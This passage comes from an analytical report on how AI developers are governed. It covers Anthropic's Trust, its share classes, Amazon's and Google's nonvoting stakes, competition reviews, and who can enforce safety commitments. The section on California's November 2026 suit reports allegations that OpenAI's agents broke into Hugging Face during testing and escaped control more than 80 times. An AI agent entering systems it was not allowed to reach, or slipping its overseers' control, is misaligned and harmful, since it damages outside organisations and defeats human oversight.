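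The founders' share blocks the other route to control, which is buying enough ordinary shares to choose the remaining three directors and decide most stockholder votes. Because of it, public shareholders together hold 49.9% of the votes, however many shares Anthropic issues. If most of the founders can't agree how to vote, their share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The share lapses once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. After that, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which slows down a hostile buyer.

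These arrangements do more to protect Anthropic from its investors than to protect the public from the company. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a blog post on the prospectus, thezvi judges the Trust to be a good governance body but not an AI safety body. None of the four trustees has worked mainly on AI safety, which supports his view. The board has a safety and risk committee, made up of Narasimhan and Liddell, but no publicly reported term gives it the power to halt a release, which OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has.

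### Who can overrule the Trust

Until October 2026, the rules for changing the Trust were mostly secret. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, criticized Anthropic for courting investors while withholding the terms governing a body that could block major decisions. According to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026), Anthropic published the trust agreement and the founders' agreement four days later, among the exhibits to its prospectus.

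The Trust's power has no expiry date, but people other than the trustees can change it. When Anthropic introduced the Trust in 2023, it described a failsafe that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders alter the Trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic justified this as a way to correct mistakes in an untested design. According to thezvi, the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust under the structure adopted for the listing.

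Employees hold Class E shares, which carry votes on a few special matters but no claim on profits. According to thezvi, an employee's votes depend almost entirely on how much of their Anthropic stock they have pledged to charity. This partly addresses the worry about employees as "superstakeholders", since those with the most votes have given up the most money, but their colleagues, careers and remaining stock still depend on the company's success.

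Amazon and Google cannot vote to weaken the Trust, and buying more voteless shares would not change that. An investor that wanted to weaken it would have to convince the founders and the staff. Under the charter that loops examined, the Trust also had a right to advance notice of certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. If Anthropic's managers had agreed to hand such a model to Amazon outright, the trustees would have had time to ask their directors to stop it.

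### What Amazon and Google hold

Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which have the same claim on profits as ordinary shares but no votes, except where the law requires them. A share that Amazon sells to an unaffiliated buyer becomes an ordinary voting share, so the restriction depends on who holds the share. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Amazon has neither a director nor an observer on the board. Google was in the same position in March 2025, when Android Police's *Court documents show Google is heavily invested in AI startup Anthropic* reported that it owned 14% of Anthropic and could own no more than 15%.

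| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Stake after the listing | 14.7% | 13.7% |
| Ceiling on ownership | 12% | 14.99% |
| Votes | None, except where the law requires them | None, except where the law requires them |
| What Anthropic must spend on its cloud | At least $110 billion | $111 billion |
| What can release further funding | More computing capacity for Anthropic | Anthropic's revenue |

Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Amazon's stake is above the ceiling set for it, but doesn't explain why. The stake and the ceiling are probably percentages of different share totals. Amazon's stake gains about $1.9 billion in value for each dollar the share price rises, so Amazon holds roughly 1.9 billion shares. Anthropic gave 846.8 million shares, which Lichtenberg puts at about 5% of the company, to its own charitable fund.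 That implies a total of about 17 billion shares, presumably including some not yet issued. Amazon owns about 11% of that total, just under the ceiling.

The ceiling also limits Amazon less than it appears to. Amazon made much of its investment through convertible notes, which are loans it can exchange for shares at a price fixed in advance. Some of these notes convert at about $2.09 a share. A $1 million note would become about 478,000 shares, worth $37 million at $78 a share, the top of the price range in the last filing before the sale. If Amazon converted everything, it would own 23.8% of Anthropic, worth about $272 billion at that price.

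Amazon has not done so because it "has elected not to waive" the ceiling, according to the filing quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. The phrase suggests that Amazon could have waived it. A limit that the investor can lift does little to protect the developer, though it may be useful to Amazon, since larger stakes attract more attention from competition authorities. Meanwhile, Amazon keeps the notes and gains from any rise in Anthropic's value.

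Anthropic gave its largest investors no vote on its decisions and did not cap their profits, whereas OpenAI's founders had capped what Microsoft could earn and left it a veto over major decisions.

Delaware law gives even holders of nonvoting shares a separate class vote on charter amendments that would harm the rights of their class. Amazon holds 33.9% of the Class N shares and Google holds 31.6%, so together they could block an amendment that, for example, removed Class N's right to become voting stock when sold. Neither could do so alone, and the right to vote does not extend to how Anthropic trains or releases its models.

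Other large technology companies have also become both investors in Anthropic and its suppliers. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic promised to buy computing from Microsoft. Seven technology companies, including Google, bought $26 billion of shares alongside the public offering. Broadcom, which supplies chips, committed $42 billion in 2026 through notes at 9% interest. Anthropic can't draw this money in cash and can use it only to pay the rent it owes Broadcom for equipment.

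### No promise to stay out of frontier AI

No disclosed term limits what Amazon or Google may research, train or release themselves. Anthropic blacked out large parts of its agreements with both, including prices and revenue targets, so an undisclosed restriction is possible. But the rule Anthropic relied on allows a company to withhold only information that is not material to investors. A promise by Google not to build advanced AI would be hard to describe as immaterial, and it would contradict what Google does. The closest thing to a non-compete clause in Rijo's account applies to Anthropic's own employees, who lose their Class E shares if they join a competitor.

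Google builds the Gemini models, which compete directly with Claude. Amazon set up a team devoted to AGI in 2023, the year it first invested in Anthropic, and introduced its Nova models in December 2024. It also opened a research lab in San Francisco under David Luan, whom it had hired from the start-up Adept along with much of his staff. Over the same period, its contract with OpenAI barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI. In early 2026 Amazon became a large investor in OpenAI as well.

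Anthropic was in a poor position to ask for such a ban. Google already had two of the world's leading AI laboratories when it first invested, and it was very unlikely to close them for a minority stake in a start-up. Competition law would have been another obstacle. OpenAI could argue that it needed protection because it was sharing its secrets with Microsoft. Anthropic's case was weaker because Google's research did not depend on Anthropic's.

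The investors' freedom affects what Anthropic is willing to do alone. According to thezvi, the prospectus commits Anthropic to accepting outside evaluators into the company but treats slowing development of the most powerful models as a task for the whole industry. Anthropic also expects to lose to its competitors if it does not use AI to speed up its own research. Two of those competitors are its largest outside shareholders. Even if the Trust controlled every seat on Anthropic's board, it could not make Google slow down Gemini. Anthropic's payments for cloud computing also help Google pay for data centres.

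### Which of Anthropic's rules reach the clouds

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, sets out the safeguards it intends to apply to its own models as they become more dangerous. If Anthropic decided that a new Claude model needed better protection against theft before release, Amazon's customers would have to wait for it too. Amazon could meanwhile release a Nova model with the same abilities under its own safety framework, and Google could do the same with Gemini. Both companies can revise those frameworks without asking Anthropic.

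Anthropic's usage policy, by contrast, binds people outside the company by restricting what customers may do with Claude. Customers who use Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service or Google Cloud must accept the policy to get access, so a rule against using Claude to track dissidents applies to them as it does to Anthropic's direct customers. The policy does not cover other companies' models, so a customer who switches from Claude to Amazon's Nova in the same Bedrock account comes under Amazon's policy instead.

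In early 2026 a dispute with the US Department of Defense showed how much this difference matters. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic kept its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, the department designated it a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with every military contractor. On 27 August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026).

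Anthropic's investors supported it as a business partner but did not adopt its restrictions. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all announced in March that they would continue to offer Claude to customers for work unrelated to defence. Microsoft also filed a brief in support of Anthropic's lawsuit. But all three supplied the Pentagon with AI on terms Anthropic had rejected. Google signed its classified Gemini deal in April, the same month as its new $10 billion investment in Anthropic.

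None of the investors broke a promise. Anthropic's restrictions continued to prevent the Pentagon from using Claude in certain ways, but the Pentagon could still ask another supplier for a different model. Such restrictions keep their full effect only if the customer has no good substitute, and here Anthropic's own shareholders were selling the substitutes.

Reuters reported in March that some investors were pressing Anthropic to calm the dispute, and that Dario Amodei had discussed it with Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive. Anthropic kept both restrictions and went to court. An investor with votes and a board seat might have forced a settlement, so this is fairly good evidence that the structure limited investors' influence. The evidence is weaker for disputes in which the investors' own money is at stake, because Claude's military revenue was small compared with what they earn from Claude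 elsewhere.

### How competition authorities judged the stakes

Competition authorities have examined whether these investments give an investor enough influence over a company to weaken competition. That question does not involve the Trust's safety mandate, but their findings are still useful because they had access to contracts that the public had not seen.

In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The staff had used the agency's power to demand documents from all five companies. They found that the cloud companies had obtained equity and a share of revenue in some cases, along with some rights to consultation, control and exclusivity. The developers had to spend a large part of the money they received on their investors' cloud services.

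The FTC's staff identified three possible harms. Partnerships could make chips and skilled engineers harder for other developers to get. A developer that had adapted its software to one company's chips could find it costly to switch to another's. The investors could also learn sensitive technical and commercial information that their competitors lacked. The staff did not conclude that anyone had broken the law, and the report imposed no conditions.

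The last of these concerns matters most for an investor that builds its own models. Amazon's engineers work closely with Anthropic on the design of chips and data centres, and they may learn much about how it trains Claude. A confidentiality agreement can forbid them to pass on documents, but it is less effective at preventing them from using what they have learned about which approaches fail.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined the same three partnerships as possible mergers. Under UK law, a stake can count as a merger even if it doesn't give the investor control. The lowest level of influence that qualifies is "material influence" over a company's commercial policy, which an investor can have without a majority of the votes. The next is de facto control, where the investor in practice decides that policy, and the highest is a controlling interest. The target must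 also have enough UK sales, or the companies must together have a large enough share of a UK market.

| Partnership | Date of decision | What the CMA decided |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Anthropic's UK business was too small for a review, so the CMA did not need to decide whether Amazon had influence |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | Google had not gained material influence |
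| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Microsoft had material influence from 2019 but had not gone on to gain de facto control |

The Google decision gives the most direct official support for the view that non-voting shares keep an investor from steering a company. The Amazon decision was not a clearance on the merits, though it is easily mistaken for one, and it offers no such support. The Microsoft decision shows how much influence an investor can have without a board seat. The CMA also said that this finding should not be read as a clean bill of health for the partnership.

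All of these decisions came before the investments reached their current size. When the CMA examined Amazon's investment, it totaled $4 billion. Amazon has since raised the total to $13 billion and signed a cloud contract worth at least $110 billion. Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, so its UK sales are very probably high enough for the CMA to review a new deal.

After a US court found in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, the Department of Justice proposed that Google be forced to sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. Anthropic objected that a forced sale would hurt the company's value and its ability to raise money. In March 2025 the department dropped the proposal and asked only for advance notice of Google's future AI investments.

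### Money and chips as a source of influence

Critics of voteless investment argue that a developer that depends on an investor for chips and money will listen to that investor, whatever its charter provides. Anthropic's contracts give this argument considerable support. Anthropic has committed to buy $110 billion of computing from Amazon through April 2036. It must pay the full amount even if it uses less, and it can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract. It has made commitments on similar terms to Google, for $111 billion, and Microsoft, for $31 billion.

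If Anthropic's directors held back a new model for six months because it did badly in a safety test, the company's cloud payments would continue, while the revenue meant to cover them would arrive late or go to a competitor. The delay might also cause Anthropic to miss one of the targets on which part of Google's further $30 billion can depend. Google would not have to intervene for the directors to consider these losses. Anthropic's finance staff would present the cost, and directors of a PBC have to weigh it against the risk. OpenAI's directors are not allowed to consider stockholders' financial interests when deciding a question of safety.

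The cloud companies are also Anthropic's sales channels. In the first half of 2026, 48% of its revenue, or about $7.8 billion, came through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Each decides how prominently to display Claude beside its own models and could promote its own more heavily if Anthropic became a difficult partner.

But Amazon also depends on Anthropic. It built its Rainier data centre campus to train and run Anthropic's models, and its stake in Anthropic was worth about 5% of its own market value at the time of the listing, so it would lose a great deal by withholding chips. Anthropic has also divided its computing among several suppliers so that no single one can stop its work. At the end of June 2026 it held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to do without Google's next payment for some time. OpenAI had no such reserve and no second large supplier when it negotiated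 with Microsoft in 2019.

The suppliers' interests also differ. Google would benefit if Claude fell behind Gemini, but it would lose as a shareholder in Anthropic and as its supplier of computing. It is hard to say which interest would prevail, and Google's managers may not agree among themselves. On safety, though, Amazon and Google have mostly the same interests. As shareholders and suppliers of computing, both gain when Anthropic trains larger models and sells more of them. They have little to gain from a long pause, unless an accident would cost them more than the pause would.

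The protection is therefore strongest against an investor that wants something specific, such as a merger, a new chief executive or the removal of a usage rule. Amazon has no vote it could use to demand any of these, and the dispute with the Pentagon suggests that persuasion alone may fail. The protection is weakest against the general pressure to grow, which comes from contracts that Anthropic itself signed. The trustees can resist that pressure only through the directors they elect, and would have to do so before the company commits to another decade of payments. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first in a planned annual series, closes with a commentary from the Trust. Those commentaries would be a natural place for the trustees to publish their view of such contracts.

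## Who can enforce the commitments

Anthropic's public shareholders cannot outvote its founders or its trustees, but those with enough stock can sue its directors for neglecting the company's public benefit. State attorneys general, donors and parties to a contract can also sue over a developer's commitments. Most of these claims are against the developer or its directors, and only a few are against a parent or an investor.

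### Stockholders of a public benefit corporation

Section 365 of the Delaware Code requires a PBC's directors to balance profit, the public benefit and the interests of the people the company affects. Under Section 367, shareholders can sue over that balance only if they together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%.

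Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, so 2% of it is $35 billion, which very few holders own. The listing lowered the threshold for suing to $2 million of stock, or about one share in every 875,000, which a small pension fund or a few dozen employees together could meet. OpenAI is still private, and at its valuation of $852 billion, plaintiffs need about $17 billion of its shares. For now, mainly the Foundation, Microsoft and a few other large investors can sue.

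The right to sue under section 367 depends on share ownership rather than voting power, so Amazon and Google qualify even though their Anthropic stock carries no votes. Plaintiffs who sue on the company's behalf must also satisfy section 327, which generally requires them to have owned stock when the board made the disputed decision, so a campaign group that bought shares after a reckless release would be too late to challenge it.

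Winning a lawsuit is much harder than qualifying to bring one. Suppose Anthropic's directors read a memo on a model's risks and a forecast that waiting would cost $3 billion, then release the model six weeks before an outside laboratory finishes testing it. Section 365 protects them if their decision was informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The memo is good evidence that they were informed. Owning Anthropic stock does not by itself make them interested, and many sensible people would have released the model.

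According to *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)*, by the Delaware lawyers Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo (2020), a plaintiff would have to allege that the board stopped pursuing one of the three interests, pursued it so weakly that it consciously disregarded it, or made a trade-off no rational person would make. A board that discusses safety at every meeting but usually chooses speed has not done any of these things.

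The remedy is also limited. Unless a director had a conflict of interest, the plaintiff would have to seek an injunction instead of damages. An injunction could stop a planned release, but it would achieve little once customers had the model, and lawyers who are paid a share of damages would have little reason to take the case. Stockholders might be helped by their right to demand board minutes and similar records for a proper purpose. But minutes that record a long discussion of the risks would probably also show that the board was informed.

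The same rules protect cautious directors. If Anthropic held back a model and a hedge fund sued over the lost sales, the directors would win. Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo consider this a great advantage of the PBC, because the directors of an ordinary Delaware company must ultimately aim to increase its value. PBC status therefore allows a board to be cautious but rarely requires it.

OpenAI's stockholders may have a stronger claim on safety issues, because the company's certificate requires directors to consider only the mission when deciding them. A director who approved a dangerous release to protect revenue would have broken that clause, even if the decision balanced competing interests reasonably. Section 367 restricts only suits to enforce the balancing duty, so a stockholder with less than 2% of the shares could argue that its ownership minimum does not apply to a suit over the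 safety clause. The argument is untested, and the stockholder would still have to prove what the director had considered.

None of these suits restrains a parent. If Calder owns all of Lantern, the only stockholder that could sue Lantern's directors is Calder, which chose them. Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo also raise the possibility of a "double derivative" suit, in which a stockholder of the parent enforces a claim that belongs to the subsidiary. A Calder stockholder would first have to ask Calder's board to act, or show that asking would be futile. The two lawyers think Delaware's test may make such a suit largely impractical. Even a successful suit would only hold Lantern to its own purpose and would not restrict Forge, Calder's other laboratory.

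### How xAI gave up its benefit status

A company can also end the duty by changing its charter. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, the state's version of a PBC. This status required xAI to have an outsider assess its effect on society each year and to publish a report, according to The Decoder.

xAI dropped its public benefit corporation status in May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its public purpose. According to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, CNBC reported the change the following year, relying on state records. People who saw the status as a safeguard therefore had no chance to object beforehand.

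Musk's SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). By then xAI was no longer a benefit corporation, so SpaceX inherited no duty to consider the public benefit. Keeping that status would have done little for outsiders under a rule like Delaware's, because only shareholders can sue over how directors balance profit against public benefit, and a parent that owns every share is the only shareholder.

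Delaware has made it easier for companies to gain or drop PBC status. The Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019) shows that an ordinary company once needed the approval of two-thirds of its voting stock to become a PBC. The current subchapter requires no special vote for either change, so the rules for ordinary charter amendments apply unless the company's charter is stricter. OpenAI's PBC could not drop its mission this way without getting the Foundation's approval and notifying California, but xAI had no charity above it and no agreement with a state.

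### Attorneys general and charitable assets

California's charity statute makes the state's attorney general primarily responsible for ensuring that charities follow their founding documents and for protecting their assets. The statute also covers charities from other states that do business or hold assets in California, so Attorney General Rob Bonta has authority over a foundation organized in Delaware.

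The statute also covers "public benefit corporations", which in California are a kind of nonprofit, not the for-profit PBCs of Delaware law. Bonta's charity powers therefore apply to the OpenAI Foundation and what it owns, including its shares in OpenAI Group PBC. They do not let him review the PBC's business decisions as if the company were a charity. They also do not obviously apply to Anthropic or Google DeepMind, since no charity controls those companies.

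The October 2025 memorandum also gives California contractual rights. Its only parties are the California Attorney General and the Foundation, and disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. If the PBC ignored an order from the safety committee, the Attorney General's claim under the memorandum would be against the Foundation for breaching it. He would have no such claim against Microsoft, which did not sign.

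Bonta could also try to reopen the deal if he found that OpenAI had hidden a material fact. His promise not to object to the recapitalization depends on the accuracy and completeness of what OpenAI told him, and he reserved all his rights. He could therefore argue that the promise no longer bound him and ask a court to protect the charity's assets. He would have a difficult case by now, because investors have put in large sums relying on the new structure and a judge would hesitate to undo it.

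Outsiders can ask an attorney general to act but cannot force him to. In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organizations urged Bonta to revisit the agreement in light of evidence from Musk's trial, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). Bonta cannot cancel the memorandum alone, because it ends only if both parties agree in writing. Under the same clause, a future attorney general and the Foundation could end it without consulting anyone else.

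### California's suit of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the July attack in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. He filed in San Francisco Superior Court, the court named in the memorandum. But IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) lists only two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance. Neither relies on the memorandum or on charity law, so Bonta could bring the same claims against a company with no charitable history.

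California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its development and testing, and let its agents enter other organizations' systems without permission. California also claims public nuisance, which is conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. To win that claim, it must persuade the court that the harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value.

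Much will depend on what OpenAI knew before July. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. The complaint also cites OpenAI's report to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Not all of those cases were attacks on outsiders, and the report might also help OpenAI, since counting and disclosing its failures makes it look less like a company that deceives the public.

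The state wants an injunction that changes how OpenAI works and an order making it surrender profits from the alleged misconduct. It also asks for a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of the 80 cases as one violation by both defendants, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total could be far higher if the court counted violations by the number of people misled. The injunction matters most for safety, because a judge could order specific safeguards and punish OpenAI for ignoring them.

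Bonta has not explained why he left the memorandum out, but its terms suggest some reasons. It binds the Foundation, but the PBC ran the tests. Its clearest safety power is the committee's right to halt a release, and these agents escaped before any release. A claim for breach would also bring no civil penalties. Bonta reserved his other rights, so he may still use the memorandum later.

OpenAI objects that California is singling it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since July (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

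If California wins, laws against deception could make safety promises enforceable even when no contract contains them. A company that publishes a testing policy and secretly ignores it may have misled its customers, even though it promised them nothing individually. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm that they attribute to ChatGPT, so a state does not need power over a charity to bring a developer to court. But a firm can reduce its legal risk by promising less, a drawback that Bradshaw also saw in the English parent company cases.

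This kind of claim can reach a parent or an investor, but only for its own conduct. California named the Foundation, a parent, as a defendant alongside the PBC, and listed 100 "Does" as placeholders for parties it may name later. If Google misled Californians about how it tests Gemini, the state could sue Google, but it could not use this law to make Google follow Anthropic's policies.

### Donors and *Musk v. Altman*

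Elon Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman in federal court, arguing that his gifts had created a charitable trust, which must be used for a stated charitable purpose. Musk said OpenAI had broken the trust by becoming a closed, commercial business.

In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's conversion immediately, but Fortune (2025) reported that she was inclined to block it if Musk could prove that a trust existed. A single donor therefore had some prospect of blocking the restructuring.

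#### Whether a donor may sue

OpenAI argued that a donor cannot enforce a charitable trust, which traditionally only the attorney general could do. The judge rejected this argument in January 2026, in a ruling reproduced in FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). She relied on *Holt* (1964), in which California's Supreme Court let other people with a special interest in a charity sue, partly because an attorney general cannot pursue every case. After *Holt*, a California court had let a donor sue because the University of California, Los Angeles, had not properly filled a professorship in heart and chest surgery.

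Musk made many of his gifts through donor-advised funds. The charity that runs such a fund legally owns the money but normally sends it where the donor suggests. OpenAI said that Musk had given up any legal interest by donating this way. The judge disagreed, and Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) quotes her concern that OpenAI's view would reduce enforcement of many charitable trusts. Her reasoning helps future donors, though other judges need not follow it.

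A donor must also have attached a specific purpose to the gift, such as medical research, because money given for a charity's general use creates no trust. Musk claimed he had given on the conditions that OpenAI be open source and remain a nonprofit, and the judge found enough evidence for a trial. Neither condition required OpenAI to test its models or hold back dangerous ones, and strict enforcement of the open-source condition might have required it to publish dangerous models.

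#### The claim against Microsoft

Musk also accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting a breach of duty. Under California law, such a claim requires that the defendant knew of the breach and gave substantial help. The claim did not depend on Microsoft having signed OpenAI's charter or any promise to Musk, so it offered an unusual way to hold an investor responsible for what happened to a developer's mission.

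The judge let Musk's claim against Microsoft go to trial because of what Microsoft's executives had written. In 2018 Kevin Scott, the technology chief, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans, and could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back". Notes from a 2020 meeting recorded a worry about getting "caught up in something". Microsoft argued that OpenAI had assured it in each investment agreement that the deal broke no obligation to anyone else. The judge thought this contradicted Musk's account but did not defeat it. She dismissed his two other claims against Microsoft, for unjust enrichment and for interfering with a contract.

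If courts accept this reasoning more widely, investors in a nonprofit's business will have to take its purposes seriously before investing. They might also ask fewer questions and write fewer frank emails, since the claim depends on proof of what they knew.

#### The verdict of May 2026

The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026. Musk's lawyer compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and sold the Picassos. OpenAI answered that the nonprofit's stake was worth roughly $200 billion, making the nonprofit one of the best-funded charities in the world. Musk wanted the court to unwind the restructuring, remove Altman and Brockman, and return up to $150 billion to charity. On 18 May, nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late.

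The time limits differed by claim. IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives cut-off dates of August 2021, August 2022 and November 2021 for the three counts. The August 2021 date fits the three-year limit on the charitable trust claim, counted back from when Musk filed the suit. Musk said he discovered the breach only around the time of Microsoft's $10 billion investment, which the companies agreed to in January 2023. But Altman had sent him a draft term sheet for the capped-profit company in 2018, and in September 2020 Musk publicly called OpenAI "essentially captured by Microsoft".

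Any donor whose charity changes in small steps would face the same difficulty as Musk. A donor who sues at the first step may be told that nothing serious has happened yet, but if the donor waits for the last step, the deadline to sue may have passed. Attorneys general are better placed, since California gives its attorney general ten years to sue over charitable assets.

Press accounts disagree about who rejected the claim that Microsoft aided a breach of trust by OpenAI. The Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reported that jurors found for Microsoft because the claim was late. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) reported that the jurors never reached the claim and that the judge dismissed it from the bench. The verdict form supports Law360's account. According to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*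 (2026), a Chinese-language legal commentary, the jurors decided whether the trust and unjust enrichment claims were late and then stopped, as the form instructed. Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging* explains that the aiding claim failed because it depended on the trust claim, which had failed. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether Microsoft had knowingly helped OpenAI breach a trust.

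The jury was only advisory, so the decision belonged to the judge. She accepted the verdict the same day and formally adopted it on 20 May. The outcome does not settle whether OpenAI abandoned its mission. It also does not settle questions about safety, since the judge repeatedly kept evidence on that subject out of the trial. She remarked on the irony that Musk, who warned of the dangers of OpenAI's for-profit structure, was building his own for-profit AI company.

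#### The appeal and the remaining claims

Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Other parts of the case were still open, so he first needed the judge to enter a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. He asked for one on 19 May. By 10 August she had not entered it, and he had not filed a notice of appeal. xAI did file an appeal, but in a different case, about trade secrets.

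*Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the judge has suggested an appeal would be difficult, because when Musk should have known of the breach is a question of fact. Appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact. The use of an advisory jury adds some uncertainty. Shari Diamond, a law professor who studies juries, told Bloomberg Law that an advisory verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court, which would have to review the judge's own decision (*Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal*, 2026).

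*Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (2026), a commentary from the University of Western Australia, concludes that the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce nonprofits' rules. Few charities have a donor who can pay for a three-week trial against two of the world's richest companies. Musk also ran a competitor, which let OpenAI portray the suit as sabotage.

### Parties to a contract

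A party to a contract can sue anyone else who signed it, including a parent or an investor. OpenAI could therefore have sued Microsoft to enforce the research ban, which no charter or charity law could have imposed. The usual remedy is damages, a sum that puts the claimant where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise.

Damages are a poor remedy for broken safety promises, because the party they were made to often loses little money. Suppose the PBC releases a model that the safety committee has halted, and the Foundation sues under their contract. The release may have raised the value of the Foundation's shares, leaving it with no obvious loss. Even if a court awarded it $1 billion, the Foundation would in effect bear about $260 million of that itself, because it owns about 26% of the PBC.

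The better remedy is a court order either to do what the contract requires (specific performance) or not to do what it forbids (an injunction). Courts grant these orders when money would be inadequate and the promise is clear enough to supervise. A promise not to train any model with more than 10^26 FLOP before 2030 would probably pass that test. The "appropriate safety guardrails" term in Microsoft's October 2025 licence might not, unless the full contract defines it. The claimant would also need to seek a temporary order immediately, because a training run can finish long before a trial begins.

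#### Why the public usually cannot sue

A contract often benefits people who did not sign it, but they can enforce it only if the parties meant them to have that right. California's Supreme Court applied this rule strictly in *Martinez v. Socoma* (1974). Companies had taken federal money to train and hire unemployed residents of East Los Angeles, and the residents sued when the companies did not provide the jobs. Although the programme existed to help the residents, the court held that they had no claim because the government had not intended to make the companies answerable to each of them.

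In *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019) the same court restated the test. An outsider must show that benefiting people like them was a motivating purpose of the contract, and that letting them sue fits the parties' aims and reasonable expectations. A Californian who feared an unsafe model could argue that the memorandum with OpenAI exists to protect the public. But the memorandum names only two parties, and a court would be reluctant to conclude that they meant to let nearly 40 million residents sue. The research ban would be even harder for an outsider to enforce, since its main purpose was probably commercial.

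#### How the parties can cancel the terms

Parties can generally end or rewrite their contract whenever they agree to, as OpenAI and Microsoft did with the research ban and the AGI clause. Anyone who supported the partnership in 2019 because OpenAI's board could withhold AGI from Microsoft had no right to be consulted when the companies changed the terms.

Outsiders may find it easier to attack a restriction on an investor than to enforce one. In what remains of Musk's case, he and xAI argue that OpenAI and Microsoft broke competition law, partly by restricting OpenAI's investors from funding competitors. Competition law lets a business sue in its own right if such terms injure it. The judge has expressed doubts about these claims because competition in AI is fierce, but she has not dismissed them. A person who wanted a developer to restrain its investors for safety reasons would have no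 comparable right.

Better drafting could solve part of this problem. The parties could name an independent body that can enforce the safety terms and must consent to any changes to them. England's Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 lets an outsider named in the contract sue on it. Unless the contract provides otherwise, the parties cannot cancel this right once the outsider has told the company bound by the promise that it accepts. No known agreement with Microsoft, Google or Amazon gives an outside body such a right over their AI research.

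| Who can sue | Against whom | On what claim | Main remedy | Does it reach a parent or investor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholders with 2% of a PBC, or $2 million of shares if it is listed and that is less | The PBC's directors | Failure to balance the three interests | Injunction | No |
| An attorney general with power over the charity | The charity and its directors | Misuse of charitable assets | Orders to protect or restore the assets | A nonprofit parent, such as the OpenAI Foundation |
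| California's attorney general, under the memorandum | The OpenAI Foundation | Breach of the agreement | An order to perform it | The Foundation, but not Microsoft or other investors |
| A state attorney general, under general business law | Any company that deceives or endangers the state's public | Unfair competition or public nuisance | Injunction, penalties and surrender of profits | Yes, for its own conduct |
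| A donor who attached a specific purpose to a gift | The charity, its leaders and those who knowingly helped them | Breach of charitable trust, or aiding a breach of duty | Return of assets to charity | Yes, if it knew of the breach and gave substantial help |
| A party to a contract | Whoever else signed it | Breach of contract | Damages or specific performance | Only if the parent or investor signed |
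| A member of the public who relies on someone else's contract | Usually nobody | None, unless the parties meant outsiders to enforce it | Usually none | Usually not |

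## Laws that reach the corporate group

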